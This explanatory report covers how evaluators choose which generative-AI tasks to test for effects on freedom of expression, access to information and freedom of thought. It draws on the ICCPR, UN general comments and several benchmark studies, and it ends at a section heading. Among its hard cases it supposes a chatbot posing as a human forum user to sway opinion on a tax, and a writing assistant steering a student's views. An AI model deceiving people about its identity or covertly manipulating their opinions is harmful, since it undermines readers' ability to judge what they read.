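# How evaluators choose the tasks by which generative AI could affect freedom of expression, access to information and freedom of thought

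## Human rights instruments and the evaluation of AI outputs

A human rights evaluation of generative AI tests whether a model's text, images or speech could weaken rights that international law protects. Freedom of expression, access to information and freedom of thought are among the rights most exposed, because generative models now write, summarise and filter much of what people read. Researchers, consultancies and companies all run such evaluations, and they must first decide which uses of the model to test.

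One model can write headlines for a newspaper, tell a voter where to register and decide whether a reader's comment breaks a forum's rules. BSR, a nonprofit consultancy whose members include Google, Meta and Microsoft, says in *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) that other companies build a vast number of products on a general-purpose model, and that its developer probably does not know which ones while training it. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, adds in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) that such a developer may have links to harms caused by hundreds or thousands of business customers. Evaluators cannot test all of those uses, so they pick a few, and their results hold for the uses they tested.

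### The vocabulary of an evaluation

In *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025) tested how language models handle political news. Their *field of use*, the area of work or life in which people use a model, was political journalism. Within that field they chose one *task*, the specific job of writing a headline for a news article. The *output* is whatever the model produces in response to an input, here a line of text. Other tasks might produce an image, a voice recording or a decision expressed in words, such as an instruction to delete a comment.

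Political journalism is a field with many tasks, including writing headlines, summarising speeches, translating interviews and choosing which stories to send to readers' phones. A model that does one of these well may do another badly, so testing it only on headlines cannot show that it is safe for journalism.

An evaluator gets outputs by giving the model a *prompt set*, a collection of inputs. Raman and colleagues wrote twelve versions of their instruction, each followed by the text of a news article. The versions covered every combination of two style options (the house style of the Associated Press or none named), two requests (a headline that summarised the article or simply a headline) and three choices of adjectives ("clear, unbiased", "factual, informative" or none). Journalists word their requests differently, so a result that depended on a single wording would be of little use for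 understanding newsrooms.

A *metric* is a rule that turns outputs into a number or a category. The articles in this test concerned a false political claim, and one metric sorted headlines by whether they called the claim false, discredited it without quite calling it false, or left it uncorrected. Evaluators can then compare models by their share of uncorrected headlines. A *benchmark* is a prompt set and its metrics, fixed so that evaluators can run the same test on many models. Raman and colleagues ran theirs on five. *Task selection* comes before these steps and is the decision about which jobs the test will cover.

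### The Declaration, the Covenant and the states they address

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (UDHR) in 1948. Its thirty articles are the usual starting point for listing human rights, but it is not a treaty. According to the United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the responsibilities that states take on through declarations are usually not legally binding. In 1966, states put the contents of the UDHR into binding form with two treaties. One is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), and the other, its sister covenant, deals with economic, social and cultural rights. The three documents together make up the International Bill of Human Rights. In both the UDHR and the ICCPR, Article 18 covers freedom of thought and Article 19 covers opinion and expression, including the freedom to seek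 and receive information.

An evaluator who cites the UDHR is appealing to a standard that nearly every government professes. All 171 countries at a world conference in Vienna in 1993 reaffirmed their commitment to it. The ICCPR is law, but it binds only the states that have ratified it, which already numbered more than 150 in 2012.

The articles of the ICCPR are short, and their drafters worked decades before anyone had a chatbot. Much of the detail comes from the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the treaty and publishes *general comments* on how to read it. Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, describe general comments as guidance that clarifies what a treaty requires without being formally binding, and note that litigants and policymakers routinely cite them. Their example comes from the sister covenant.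 Article 11 of that treaty guarantees an adequate standard of living, "including" food, clothing and housing, and does not mention water. The committee responsible for it reasoned that the word "including" left the list open, and so found room for a right to water. An evaluator who asks whether an AI-written news summary falls under the freedom to receive information has the same sort of gap to fill, and general comments are a sensible place to look. (The Human Rights Committee is a different body from the UN Human Rights Council, whose members are states.)

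These treaties place legal duties on states. A state must respect rights by not interfering with them, protect people against interference by others, including companies, and fulfil rights by taking positive steps. If a ministry uses a model to moderate comments on its website and the model deletes criticism of the minister, the state's own duty to respect expression is at issue, because the ministry is part of the state. If a private newspaper's model deletes the same comments, the state is not automatically responsible, but it must take appropriate steps, through legislation, regulation and courts, to prevent and redress abuses by private parties. The newspaper generally has no direct obligation under the treaty, and national law largely determines whether it is liable.

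A model has no duties under the ICCPR, and its developer usually has none either, so it is imprecise to write that a model "violated Article 19", as some papers in this field do. The United Nations uses a more precise term, *adverse human rights impact*, for when an action removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a right. Tests of outputs can provide evidence about such impacts, but benchmark scores cannot settle the further legal question of whether a state has broken its obligations.

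### The responsibility of companies

Private companies build most of the widely used models, and the treaties do not bind these companies directly. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) address that gap. John Ruggie, the UN's special representative on the subject, developed the 31 principles over six years, and the Human Rights Council endorsed them that June. Under Principle 11, companies should avoid infringing on the rights of others and should address the harms in which they are involved. Principle 12 extends this responsibility to all internationally recognised rights, and the minimum includes those in the International Bill of Human Rights.

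Lawyers class the Principles as soft law, and the drafters wrote that nothing in them should be read as creating new international law obligations. The United Nations nevertheless says that companies' responsibility to respect rights is not optional, and treats it as a standard of conduct that applies over and above national law. It warns that companies that fall short may face legal, financial and reputational consequences. However, the Principles themselves do not let a reader of a misleading headline sue the model's developer.

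In the Principles, risk means the chance that a company's operations will harm people's rights, which is separate from the chance that the company will be sued. A company's responsibility also extends beyond its own acts to harms directly linked to its products through business relationships, so a developer that licenses its model to newsrooms has a reason to test headline writing even if it never publishes a news story.

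A company cannot make up for failing to respect one human right by supporting another. The United Nations says that human rights have no equivalent of a carbon offset. A benchmark that averages scores across rights is hard to reconcile with this principle, because a high score for access to information can hide a low one for freedom of thought.

The commentary on Principle 17 advises companies with very large numbers of business relationships to identify the general areas where the risk of harm is most significant and begin there. This only sets the order of work. All rights remain subject to periodic review, and the lack of a test does not show that a task is safe. According to the commentary on Principle 18, an assessment should identify "specific impacts on specific people" in the particular setting where a company operates. That wording favours testing a model at a particular job over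 testing it in the abstract.

### Scale, scope, remediability and likelihood

To set the order, the United Nations ranks harms by severity, and its commentary on Principle 14 judges severity by three things.

*Scale* is how serious the harm is for the person who suffers it. A headline that presents a false accusation against an ethnic minority as fact does far more serious harm than one that gets a minister's job title wrong. The OECD's example is an AI system that helps determine the length of criminal sentences.

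*Scope* is how many people the harm affects. The same bad headline has wide scope on the front page of a national news site and almost none in a draft that an editor discards.

*Remediability* is how far a remedy can restore people to the position they were in before the harm, or to an equivalent one. Money counts only to the extent that it does this. A voter who misses a registration deadline because a chatbot gave the wrong date cannot get that vote back. Raman and colleagues rate the remediability of headlines as limited because, although an editor can correct a headline, many people see it on social media and never see the correction.

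A harm can be severe on one of these grounds alone. If evaluators scored each criterion from 0 to 1 and multiplied the scores, a harm that ruins one person's life would get a low total because its scope is small, even though the United Nations would still count it as severe.

Practitioners also consider *likelihood*, the probability that the harm will happen, which is not part of severity in the Guiding Principles. BSR typically includes it in its assessments, and Raman and colleagues follow BSR. There is some disagreement about how much weight it should carry. In its 2012 guide, the United Nations accepts that probability may help decide the order in which a company deals with potential harms, but insists that severity matters most and that a low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe harm lower priority. The OECD defines the significance of a harm as a function of both likelihood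 and severity. It expects companies to monitor both unlikely but severe risks and likely but milder ones, and to have processes for responding to whichever they consider most significant at the time.

The two positions can lead to different priorities. If a model misstates a registration deadline in one answer out of a thousand and slants one headline out of five, an evaluator who multiplies probability by harm may well test headlines first. An evaluator who follows the UN guide has a strong reason to start with the deadline, because a vote lost to a missed deadline cannot be restored.

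Readers who move between these documents can misread the word "severity", because Raman and colleagues use it to explain only scale, while the UN text uses it to cover scale, scope and remediability together.

The criteria also work much better on tasks than on whole models. When BSR tried to apply them to generative AI in general, it found that the scope of a harm was almost always likely to be very large because so many people use the products. Scale and remediability varied too much with context to estimate confidently, and analyzing likelihood was less informative than it would have been for a specific product. Criteria can't be used for ranking if they produce nearly the same result everywhere, or no result, but these can be used that way when applied to specific tasks such as writing headlines or answering questions about voting.

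### Two ways of choosing tasks

Evaluators have chosen tasks from opposite starting points. Raman and colleagues, who developed their method at the Human Rights Center of the University of California, Berkeley, start from a real use. They pick a field, look at who acts on the model's outputs there, and work out which rights those outputs could affect and through which tasks. In political journalism, they chose headlines, which could affect access to information and freedom of thought.

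Others start from a list of rights and turn it into test questions. For *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,124 questions covering all thirty articles of the UDHR, each tied to a particular article. They put the questions to four chat models and had experts label the 4,496 responses as aligned with the Declaration, partially aligned, misaligned or not applicable. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) covers only Articles 4 to 27. It leaves out the first three articles because they are the foundation for the others, and the last three because they deal with how people can use their rights. Thais and colleagues also begin with the law, but their pilot benchmark tests whether models can reason correctly about violations of the right to water.

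Whether evaluators start from a list of articles or from a use of the model affects what kind of output they judge. Raad and colleagues, for example, ask whether police should patrol certain neighbourhoods more heavily on the basis of crime statistics. The model's output is an opinion on a policy, which the metric compares with the principle of non-discrimination in Article 2. In the headline test, the output is something a newsroom could publish, and the metrics concern what readers would learn from it. Starting from the list ensures that every article is tested, but the questions may not resemble what people ask models in practice. Evaluators who start from a use stay closer to practice but test only the rights they thought to connect with that use.

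## What freedom of expression, access to information, opinion and thought protect

An evaluator has to know what a right covers to connect it with a use of a model. The law treats expression and access to information differently from opinion and thought. A state can sometimes justify limiting what people say or read, but never interfering with what they think. The four are easy to confuse because two neighbouring articles contain them all and a single output can affect several of them.

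### Articles 18 and 19

Article 18 of the UDHR groups thought with conscience and religion, and Article 19 puts opinion, expression and information into one sentence.

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) keeps most of that wording but divides it into numbered paragraphs with different levels of protection. Article 18(1) covers thought, conscience and religion. Article 19(1) gives everyone the right "to hold opinions without interference". Article 19(2) covers expression, which includes seeking, receiving and imparting "information and ideas of all kinds" in speech, writing, print, art or any other medium.

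| Freedom | UDHR | ICCPR | May a state limit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought | Article 18 | Article 18(1) | No |
| Opinion | Article 19 | Article 19(1) | No |
| Expression, including seeking and receiving information | Article 19 | Article 19(2) | Yes, on the conditions in Article 19(3) |
| Practising a religion or belief | Article 18 | Article 18(1) | Yes, on the conditions in Article 18(3) |

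Article 19(2) protects access to information through the words "seek" and "receive", not in a separate paragraph. A reader who gets a chatbot's summary of a news story is therefore exercising the same right as the journalist who published it.

Regional treaties protect some of these rights differently. Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights protects a combined right to thought and expression. Shaheed (2021), writing as the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, observes in *Freedom of thought* that the protection of thought does not seem to be absolute under that article. European evaluators may also work from the European Convention on Human Rights. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which deals with freedom of expression, is based on that convention. An evaluator who writes "freedom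 of thought" without naming a treaty therefore leaves it unclear how strongly the right is protected.

### What counts as expression

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) is the fullest guide to Article 19. Its definition of "expression" covers political argument, journalism, teaching, religious discourse, art and possibly advertising, in every electronic form, and includes material that many people find deeply offensive. The public also has a right to receive what the media produce. The committee asks states to encourage independent and diverse media so that audiences, including linguistic and ethnic minorities, can get a wide range of information and ideas.

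The Covenant's rights belong to individuals, so a chatbot has no freedom of expression. When a model refuses, deletes or distorts something, the evaluator has to identify the people whose freedom of expression this affects. They may be the user who typed the request, the reader who would have seen the result, or the commenter whose post a moderation model removed.

"Access to information" also has a narrower meaning, and papers on AI often switch between the two. Broadly, it is the freedom to look for and receive information from anyone willing to give it. The narrower meaning is a right of access to information that public bodies hold, whatever its form, source or date, which the UN Human Rights Committee finds in Article 19(2). States should publish information of public interest without waiting for requests, keep fees reasonable, give reasons when they refuse and allow appeals. The Committee's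 general comment places no comparable duty on newspapers or software companies to open their files to the public.

### When a state may restrict expression

Article 19(3) lets a state restrict expression if the restriction has a basis in law, serves one of a few listed aims, and is necessary for that aim. Lawyers call this the three-part test, and the UN Human Rights Committee applies each part strictly.

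A rule counts as law only if the public can find it, it is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it does not leave officials free to restrict whatever they choose. The only permitted aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A measure fails the necessity test if the state could have achieved the same aim by milder means. The committee's example is a ban on advertising in one language to protect the language of another community, which is unnecessary if the state could protect that community without restricting anyone's expression. But the committee accepted a school district's decision to move a teacher to a non-teaching post after he published material hostile to a religious community, because the move protected children of that faith. The state carries the burden of proof throughout,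 and must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

Suppose a government orders AI companies to block any output that "could mislead voters". The aim is probably legitimate, since the committee accepts that states may restrict some expression to protect the right to vote. But the wording is too vague, because nobody can tell in advance what could mislead a voter, and officials would have to decide case by case. Necessity is also a problem, because the order would block satire, disputed economic forecasts and calls to boycott the election. The committee says that measures to protect voters must not block calls to boycott a vote that is not compulsory. A narrower rule against giving false dates and places for voting would be much more likely to meet these requirements.

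Article 20 of the Covenant requires states to prohibit two kinds of expression by law: propaganda for war, and advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. Even these prohibitions must satisfy Article 19(3).

The test binds states, so it is unclear how a company should apply it. In *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a study of content moderation for the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, Wisniak (2025) accepts that private platforms may enforce stricter rules than human rights law would allow a state to impose, but argues that these rules should still be necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. She adds that automated moderation systems are often too opaque for anyone to show that a removal met these conditions. An evaluator can use the test to ask whether a rule is clear, what it is for and whether a milder measure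 would work, without claiming that the company has broken the treaty.

### Why thought and opinion admit no limits

Article 19(3) permits restrictions only on "the rights provided for in paragraph 2", meaning expression, and not on the right to hold opinions in paragraph 1. Article 18(3) similarly allows limits only on the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief, for instance through worship or teaching. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) concludes that Article 18 permits no limitations "whatsoever" on freedom of thought, which covers thoughts on all matters, not only religious ones, and that the right to hold opinions has the same unconditional protection.

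States may not suspend freedom of thought or opinion, even in an emergency. Article 4 allows a state to suspend some of its obligations (known as derogation) during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but Article 4(2) exempts Article 18 from this. Article 4(2) does not mention Article 19, which protects opinion, but the UN Human Rights Committee reasoned that suspending freedom of opinion can never become necessary. The committee did not explain why. A likely reason is that an opinion a person neither voices nor acts on cannot damage someone's reputation or disturb public order, so the usual grounds for restriction do not apply.

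Human rights lawyers call this protected area the *forum internum*, the inner sphere of thought, conscience, belief and opinion. Its counterpart is the *forum externum*, where people express and act on what they think, and where states may impose limits.

Because freedom of thought is protected absolutely, lawyers have to define it narrowly. An evaluator can describe almost any deletion as an interference with expression and consider later whether it was justified. Interference with thought can never be justified, so if every slanted article interfered with its readers' thoughts, every opinionated newspaper would be violating their rights. According to Shaheed, the drafters of the ICCPR foresaw this problem and reasoned that "coercion" should not include moral or intellectual persuasion. He is similarly wary of proposals to give *expressions* of thought the same absolute protection as thought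 itself, since that could indirectly rewrite the rules on free expression.

The same difficulty arises with private chatbot conversations. Some scholars argue that diaries, search histories and the contents of a phone are part of a person's thinking, in which case a chat log might be too. Shaheed notes that the right to privacy already protects such records, but a state may limit that right. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief from ODIHR, the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, asks when that weaker protection is enough. Courts have yet to settle these questions. The brief cites academic proposals to consider how severe the mental effects are, what method someone used to reveal or change a mental state, whether the person kept control of their thoughts afterwards, and how vulnerable they were.

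There is very little case law on freedom of thought. More than a hundred national constitutions recognise the right, but by Shaheed's count in 2021 the Human Rights Committee had considered it in at most one complaint, *Kang v. Republic of Korea*. In two other cases the committee found a violation of freedom of expression and saw no need to discuss freedom of thought. An evaluator who claims that a chatbot threatens freedom of thought is therefore relying mainly on commentary.

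### Shaheed's four attributes of freedom of thought

International law does not define "thought", and neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about what it is. Shaheed tried to make the right to freedom of thought usable anyway by working out what it would have to protect. He consulted psychologists, neuroscientists, religious leaders, technology companies and states, and proposed four possible attributes of that right.

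The first is the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts. The committee already wrote in General comment No. 22 that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts or adherence to a religion.

The second is freedom from punishment for one's thoughts, whether real or inferred. Shaheed cites reports that Chinese authorities use "emotion detection" technology to infer criminal states of mind, which could lead to sanctions. The right is at stake even if the inference is wrong, because the person still suffers for what someone believes they think. The same concern would arise if a language model labelled some students extremists based on their essays and the school acted on the label.

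The third attribute is protection from impermissible alteration of thought, which Shaheed divides into coercion, modification and manipulation. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification changes the brain directly, for example with forcibly administered drugs. Manipulation takes control of a person's own psychological processes. A text model is most likely to raise concerns about manipulation, which Shaheed would judge case by case when it is suspected, looking at factors such as consent, concealment, unequal power and harm.

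The fourth is an enabling environment, meaning that states should help create conditions in which people can think freely, for example through education and access to information. This is the least settled of the four. Some of the people Shaheed consulted doubted that it is a legal obligation, and others feared that a government with a duty to create "ideal" conditions for thought would use it to justify propaganda and media control.

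Shaheed presented the list as a first attempt and asked UN bodies to clarify the right, including through a new general comment. The list has been reasonably useful in practice. ODIHR based its 2025 account of the right on the same four attributes, and Amnesty International's *Violations in the Shell* (2026), a report on generative AI, covers freedom of thought in its own legal section, separately from expression.

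### Thinking and its results

The drafters of the ICCPR commented that thought and opinion were close in meaning but not identical, without explaining the difference. ODIHR has since described thought as the activity of thinking, from the first stimulus to the output, and opinion as one of its provisional outputs. "Provisional" fits the legal position, since the UN Human Rights Committee says freedom of opinion includes changing one's mind at any time and for any reason.

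A voter might ask a chatbot about a proposal to make city buses free. Comparing the costs with the benefits is thought, and the view she ends up with is an opinion. A chatbot that lays out good arguments on each side may change her opinion without impairing her thinking. Another might do the thinking for her but leave her opinion unchanged, because it gives her a verdict she would have reached anyway. An evaluator who only surveys people's opinions before and after would flag the first chatbot but wouldn't notice that the second had done the voter's thinking for her.

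Shaheed describes thought and expression as a feedback loop, because people develop their ideas by exchanging them. He quotes Canada's Supreme Court, which remarked that thoughts often take shape only when they are expressed. Restricting what people may say can therefore stunt their thinking, even though the law treats the two as separate rights.

Raman and colleagues, in their study of headlines, define freedom of thought as the right to hold opinions without interference and cite Article 18 of the ICCPR, but that wording comes from Article 19(1). Both rights are absolute, so the error does not change the strength of the protection, and the concern that repeated exposure to partisan headlines shapes what readers believe is sensible. The error does affect what an evaluator would look up and measure. Someone who follows the citation to Article 18 will find a text about conscience and religion,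 and then general comment No. 22, which is mostly about worship, conversion, schools and military service. The committee's guidance on opinion is in general comment No. 34. The label also suggests a different test, because an evaluator concerned with opinion would measure what readers believe afterwards, while one concerned with thought would measure whether they could still weigh the alternatives.

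A benchmark that reports "risks to Article 19" could mean risks to opinion, where no interference can be justified, or risks to expression, which a state may limit for good reasons. Citing the paragraph of Article 19 makes clear which right is meant.

### Is there a right to accurate information?

Much of the work on generative AI assumes that people have a right to true information. The UN human rights office speaks of access to *reliable* information. Its B-Tech Project has drawn up a taxonomy of the human rights risks of generative AI, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* introduces this taxonomy to companies and regulators. Raman and colleagues count the distortion of public-interest information as a harm to access to information, and describe "reliable and equitable access to truth" as a condition for taking part in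 democracy.

Article 19(2) of the ICCPR protects information and ideas "of all kinds" and does not require them to be true. Article 19(3) does not list falsehood as a ground for restriction, so a state that wants to ban a false statement has to show that it damages something the article does list, such as a person's reputation. The UN Human Rights Committee says that the Covenant does not allow a general ban on expressing erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. It also asks states to consider not penalising untrue statements about public figures when the speaker made an honest mistake. The right of access that the Committee describes in detail is mostly a right to information held by public bodies.

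This reluctance comes from a fear that a general right to accurate information would require someone, in practice often the government, to decide what is accurate. The people Shaheed consulted raised much the same worry about a state duty to provide the right conditions for thought.

Those who favour a right to accuracy can still cite the committee and Shaheed. The committee recognises such a right in one area, personal data, where people should be able to have errors in an authority's files about them corrected. It also says that access to government information should be "effective", which is hard to reconcile with a ministry chatbot giving a made-up filing deadline, and it treats the free flow of information on public issues as essential to voting. Shaheed cites a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights who argued that ill-informed people cannot think freely, which would make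 information a precondition of freedom of thought, an absolute right.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the committee's remarks about error concern what a state may punish. They protect a columnist with a mistaken theory about the causes of a war, but they don't excuse a company whose model gives voters the wrong registration deadline, which is a matter of fact rather than opinion. An evaluator who marks the model down for that error is not censoring anyone. On a fair reading of the sources, there is no general legal right to receive only true information, but false outputs on matters of public importance can still reduce people's ability to seek and receive information, which is enough for an adverse impact under the UN Guiding Principles.

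The disagreement is harder to resolve for contested history, disputed science and political judgement. A benchmark that penalises models for giving minority interpretations might help a newsroom choose a product. If a government made the same benchmark a legal requirement, that requirement would come close to the general ban that the committee rules out. Evaluators can most easily defend their accuracy measurements when they test only checkable claims and say which part of Article 19 they think the errors affect.

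### Four hard cases

A user asks a chatbot for a poem mocking her country's president, and the chatbot refuses. The relevant right is freedom of expression, under Article 19(2). Satirical verse is both artistic and political expression, and the UN Human Rights Committee puts an especially high value on uninhibited debate about public figures, including heads of state. The refusal doesn't affect her freedom of thought, since she can still think what she likes of the president. If the chatbot refuses because of a law against insulting the head of state, that law would probably fail the three-part test, because the committee says insult alone does not justify penalties. If it refuses because of company policy, the case against the refusal is weaker. Human poets often turn down commissions without being accused of censorship, and the user can write her own poem or try another chatbot. This defence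 is less convincing when a handful of models serve most writers and all of them refuse. The committee has a related concern about private media groups, whose dominance it says can harm the diversity of sources and views. If a chatbot mocks the opposition leader but not the president, it also discriminates on the basis of political opinion. A single refusal therefore proves little, and an evaluator would want to test many requests about politicians of different parties.

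When a model writes a headline that presents a false accusation as fact and a news site publishes it, the main concern is the readers' freedom to receive information, again under Article 19(2), with the uncertainty about accuracy that this involves. Other rights may apply more clearly. If the accusation names a person, Article 17 protects that person against unlawful attacks on their reputation. If it targets an ethnic group, the evaluator should consider discrimination and, in extreme cases, incitement under Article 20. An effect on freedom of thought is hard to argue from a single headline, because readers who are misled once can still read on, doubt and change their minds. There is a stronger case that a long run of headlines slanted the same way affects opinion. The news site also exercises its own freedom of expression by publishing, so a state that fined it for the error would have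 to justify the fine.

A writing assistant offers to finish a student's sentences in an essay on immigration, and its suggestions consistently favour one side. This most naturally concerns freedom of opinion under Article 19(1), because she may come to hold views she would not otherwise have held. It plausibly also concerns freedom of thought, because the suggestions arrive while she is still working out what to say, which is when her thoughts take shape, if the Canadian court is right. Freedom of expression is relevant too, since the essay may end up stating a position that isn't hers, and the UN Human Rights Committee holds that freedom to express an opinion includes freedom not to express one. These concerns alone don't make the assistant's behaviour an interference, because a textbook or a persuasive friend could have the same effect, and the law does not restrict ordinary persuasion.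 Whether it is an interference depends on whether she knew the suggestions were slanted and could easily reject them.

A chatbot argues against a new tax in an online forum, and none of the other users realise that it isn't human. Its arguments may be accurate and civil, so access to information is not an obvious fit, although readers do lack one relevant fact, that the speaker is a chatbot. Freedom of opinion fits better, and freedom of thought may also apply if the deception undermines people's ability to reason about what they read. Shaheed asks whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence, and here they would not be. The same posts would raise much less concern if they were clearly labelled. A metric that checks only whether each statement is true is therefore poorly suited to this case, because the chatbot could score perfectly while misleading everyone about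 who was speaking. The person or company running the account has freedom of expression, so a law requiring chatbots to identify themselves would need to pass the three-part test. It might well pass, because a label is a mild measure that leaves the arguments unchanged.

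## Tracing how an output could affect a right

In the four hard cases, it was already clear what the model had done and whom it had affected. Evaluators choosing tasks have no outputs yet, so they have to work out whom a model could affect and how. Raman and colleagues make this the first stage of their method.

### From a field of use to a task

Evaluators first choose a specific field in which people rely on a model to produce content or to support, inform or automate decisions. "Journalism" is probably too broad, because a sports desk and an investigations team would use a model for different tasks. Raman and colleagues chose political journalism because it directly influences public debate and voting, and because newsrooms have no standard practice for overseeing what models write.

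Evaluators then map the people, workflows and decisions around the model. In a newsroom, for example, a reporter might file a story. A sub-editor pastes the text into a model, asks for headlines and picks one, and a night editor approves the page. Software sends the headline to the website and to readers' phones, and some readers share it without opening the article. A model could influence or make the decisions about which headline to use, whether to approve it and which readers to notify.

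Evaluators use this map to trace which rights the model's outputs could seriously affect, and through which tasks. The same reporter might use the model to shorten an email to a colleague, who can ask what it meant if it is confusing, but readers of a headline usually can't ask anyone. Raman and colleagues chose headlines because newsrooms already used models to write them, because people often see a headline without its article, and because the lack of space forces the writer to choose what to emphasise.

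Evaluators keep a task if it could plausibly have a serious effect, even if that effect is not probable. If several tasks remain, evaluators can use the likelihood and scope of the effects to decide which to test first.

The same steps work in other fields. Raman and colleagues mention models that assess the risk of lending to loan applicants and models that flag social media posts for removal. An evaluator who mapped the lender would mainly identify possible effects on non-discrimination. Mapping the social media company would quickly lead them to the freedom of expression of people whose posts are removed.

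Evaluators have to use judgement in deciding which rights an output could affect. Raman and colleagues took access to information and freedom of thought from their own earlier study of journalism, and they argue that metrics for other rights would have had minimal value because these two were mainly at risk. That is debatable. Their test concerned a false accusation against Haitian immigrants, so non-discrimination was also an obvious candidate, and another team could reasonably have analysed it separately. Raman and colleagues did count how often headlines named the group, but they treated this as part of the scope of the harm to the other two rights.

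### Five claims

A path is easier to check when the evaluator writes it as separate claims. For any task there are five:

1. *Use:* people give the model this task.
2. *Property:* its output can have a certain property, such as being false, slanted or incomplete.
3. *Reach:* the output reaches someone, or takes effect on something they wrote.
4. *Effect:* it changes what that person can receive, say or think.
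5. *Responsibility:* the change falls within a right that someone has a responsibility to respect or protect.

Raman and colleagues do not lay out their argument this way, but their headline study relies on a version of each claim.

The path exists only if all five claims are true. An evaluator who thinks each claim is 80% likely, and treats them as independent, should give the path a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A path can therefore be doubtful even when every step sounds convincing. The task may still deserve a test, since a one-in-three chance of a serious harm is high. More research would help most on the least certain claim, because it limits confidence in the whole path.

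### Whether people use the model this way, and what it can produce

Surveys, interviews, usage logs and purchase contracts can all show that people give a model a particular task. Raman and colleagues cite earlier research on newsrooms, including a global survey from 2023. This research shows that newsrooms use some language model for headlines, but not that they use the five models in the test. However, companies are supposed to look for potential harms as well as existing ones, and a newsroom can switch from one general-purpose model to another in an afternoon. Raman and colleagues picked widely deployed commercial models, which seems good enough for this purpose.

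Sometimes the claim that people would use an output fails. Raman and colleagues also tried Grok, xAI's model, but dropped it because its headlines were rarely coherent and journalists would not have used them. Dropping Grok makes sense if an editor chooses among drafts. If software published the headlines without anyone reading them, the incoherent ones would still reach readers.

At this stage, a few examples are enough to support the property claim, perhaps from a dozen trial prompts or a reported failure. Raman and colleagues cite a press report that errors in AI translation had led to the rejection of refugees' asylum applications. That report would be a good reason to list translation as a candidate task in immigration law.

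Evaluators need to know how a model fails before they can choose a test, but they need a test to find that out. This circularity is fairly harmless, because at the selection stage they only have to show that the failure can happen. The full test then measures how often it does. A bigger danger is that evaluators only look for failures they have already heard of, so it helps to ask people who do the job what would worry them.

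People write misleading headlines too, so a bad output does not prove that the model made anything worse. Raman and colleagues partly address this problem by comparing the models' headlines with the ones the news organisations published. They concede that the published headlines reflect the outlets' own biases, so a model's headline that differs may be an improvement. The comparison helps to separate the model's contribution from the newsroom's, but it does not excuse a false headline, which misinforms readers even if a human could have made the same mistake.

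Evidence about a model's properties also goes out of date quickly. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, two of the models in the test, while the job of writing headlines has hardly changed. So an evaluator can often reuse the map of a newsroom and repeat only the test of the outputs.

### Whether the output reaches anyone

To show that outputs reach people, an evaluator can look at publishing logs, audience figures and the share of drafts that editors accept unchanged. The main objection is that if an editor reads every headline and fixes the bad ones, the public never sees the model's mistakes.

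How much protection editorial review gives depends on what editors catch. If *p* is the share of outputs with a given problem, and *c* is the share of those that editors stop, then *p*(1 − *c*) is the share of all outputs that get through with the problem. For example, a newsroom might ask a model for 1,000 headlines, of which 5% misstate a fact and another 5% are accurate but slanted. If editors stop 90% of the factual errors and 20% of the slanted headlines, they publish 5 headlines with factual errors and 40 slanted ones. These numbers are invented, but the difference is plausible because an editor can check a date against the article, whereas judging slant is partly a matter of taste, and the editor may share the slant.

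The Council of Europe recommends that its member states call for safeguards against the unsupervised use of AI in core journalistic work and require "meaningful human review and oversight before publication". The word "meaningful" matters because an editor who approves two hundred headlines in a shift may barely review them.

Human review is therefore a reason to investigate the newsroom further, not to drop the task. Raman and colleagues keep remediability out of their metrics because it depends on the organisation that uses the model, so different newsrooms can use the same test results. A newsroom with careful editors can apply its own estimate of *c*, while one that publishes automatically has to set *c* at zero.

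Some outputs take effect without anyone reading them. If a moderation model writes "remove", a comment disappears, and the commenter may never learn why. Even when someone does review an output, they can easily miss what it leaves out. An editor who asks a model to summarise reactions to a new law will not notice that the summary omits the trade unions unless she already knows they responded.

### Whether it changes what someone can receive, say or think

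The evidence an evaluator needs depends on which right is at stake. For access to information, an evaluator can compare the output with its source and check how easily the reader could have found the truth elsewhere. For freedom of expression, records of deleted posts and refused requests are useful, along with some idea of whether the person could have published elsewhere. Effects on freedom of thought are much harder to establish, because an evaluator can't tell from the outputs alone what happened in a reader's mind.

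A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline has received worse information whether or not she believes it, although the harm is greater if she does. The objection that a single headline changes very little, because readers have other sources and doubts of their own, is therefore weak against claims about access to information.

This objection is much stronger against claims about opinion and thought, and only research on people can answer it. Raman and colleagues cite studies of how headlines influence readers, but they didn't test their own headlines on readers. Their finding that models sometimes intensify an article's partisan slant therefore supports the property claim, while their evidence for the effect comes from the studies they cite. The Council of Europe points to large experiments in which subtle influence from AI tools shifted people's political opinions. Those experiments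 make an effect on opinion plausible in general, but a headline that someone glances at for two seconds may work very differently from a tool that helps them write.

Some effects appear only across many people. The Council of Europe cites research in which people came up with better product ideas with help from generative AI, but the diversity of ideas across the whole group fell by 41%. Each participant could be pleased with the result, and an evaluator who judged outputs one at a time would see no problem. Testing whether generative AI could narrow public expression therefore requires comparing many outputs with each other.

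### Whether the change falls within a right that someone must respect

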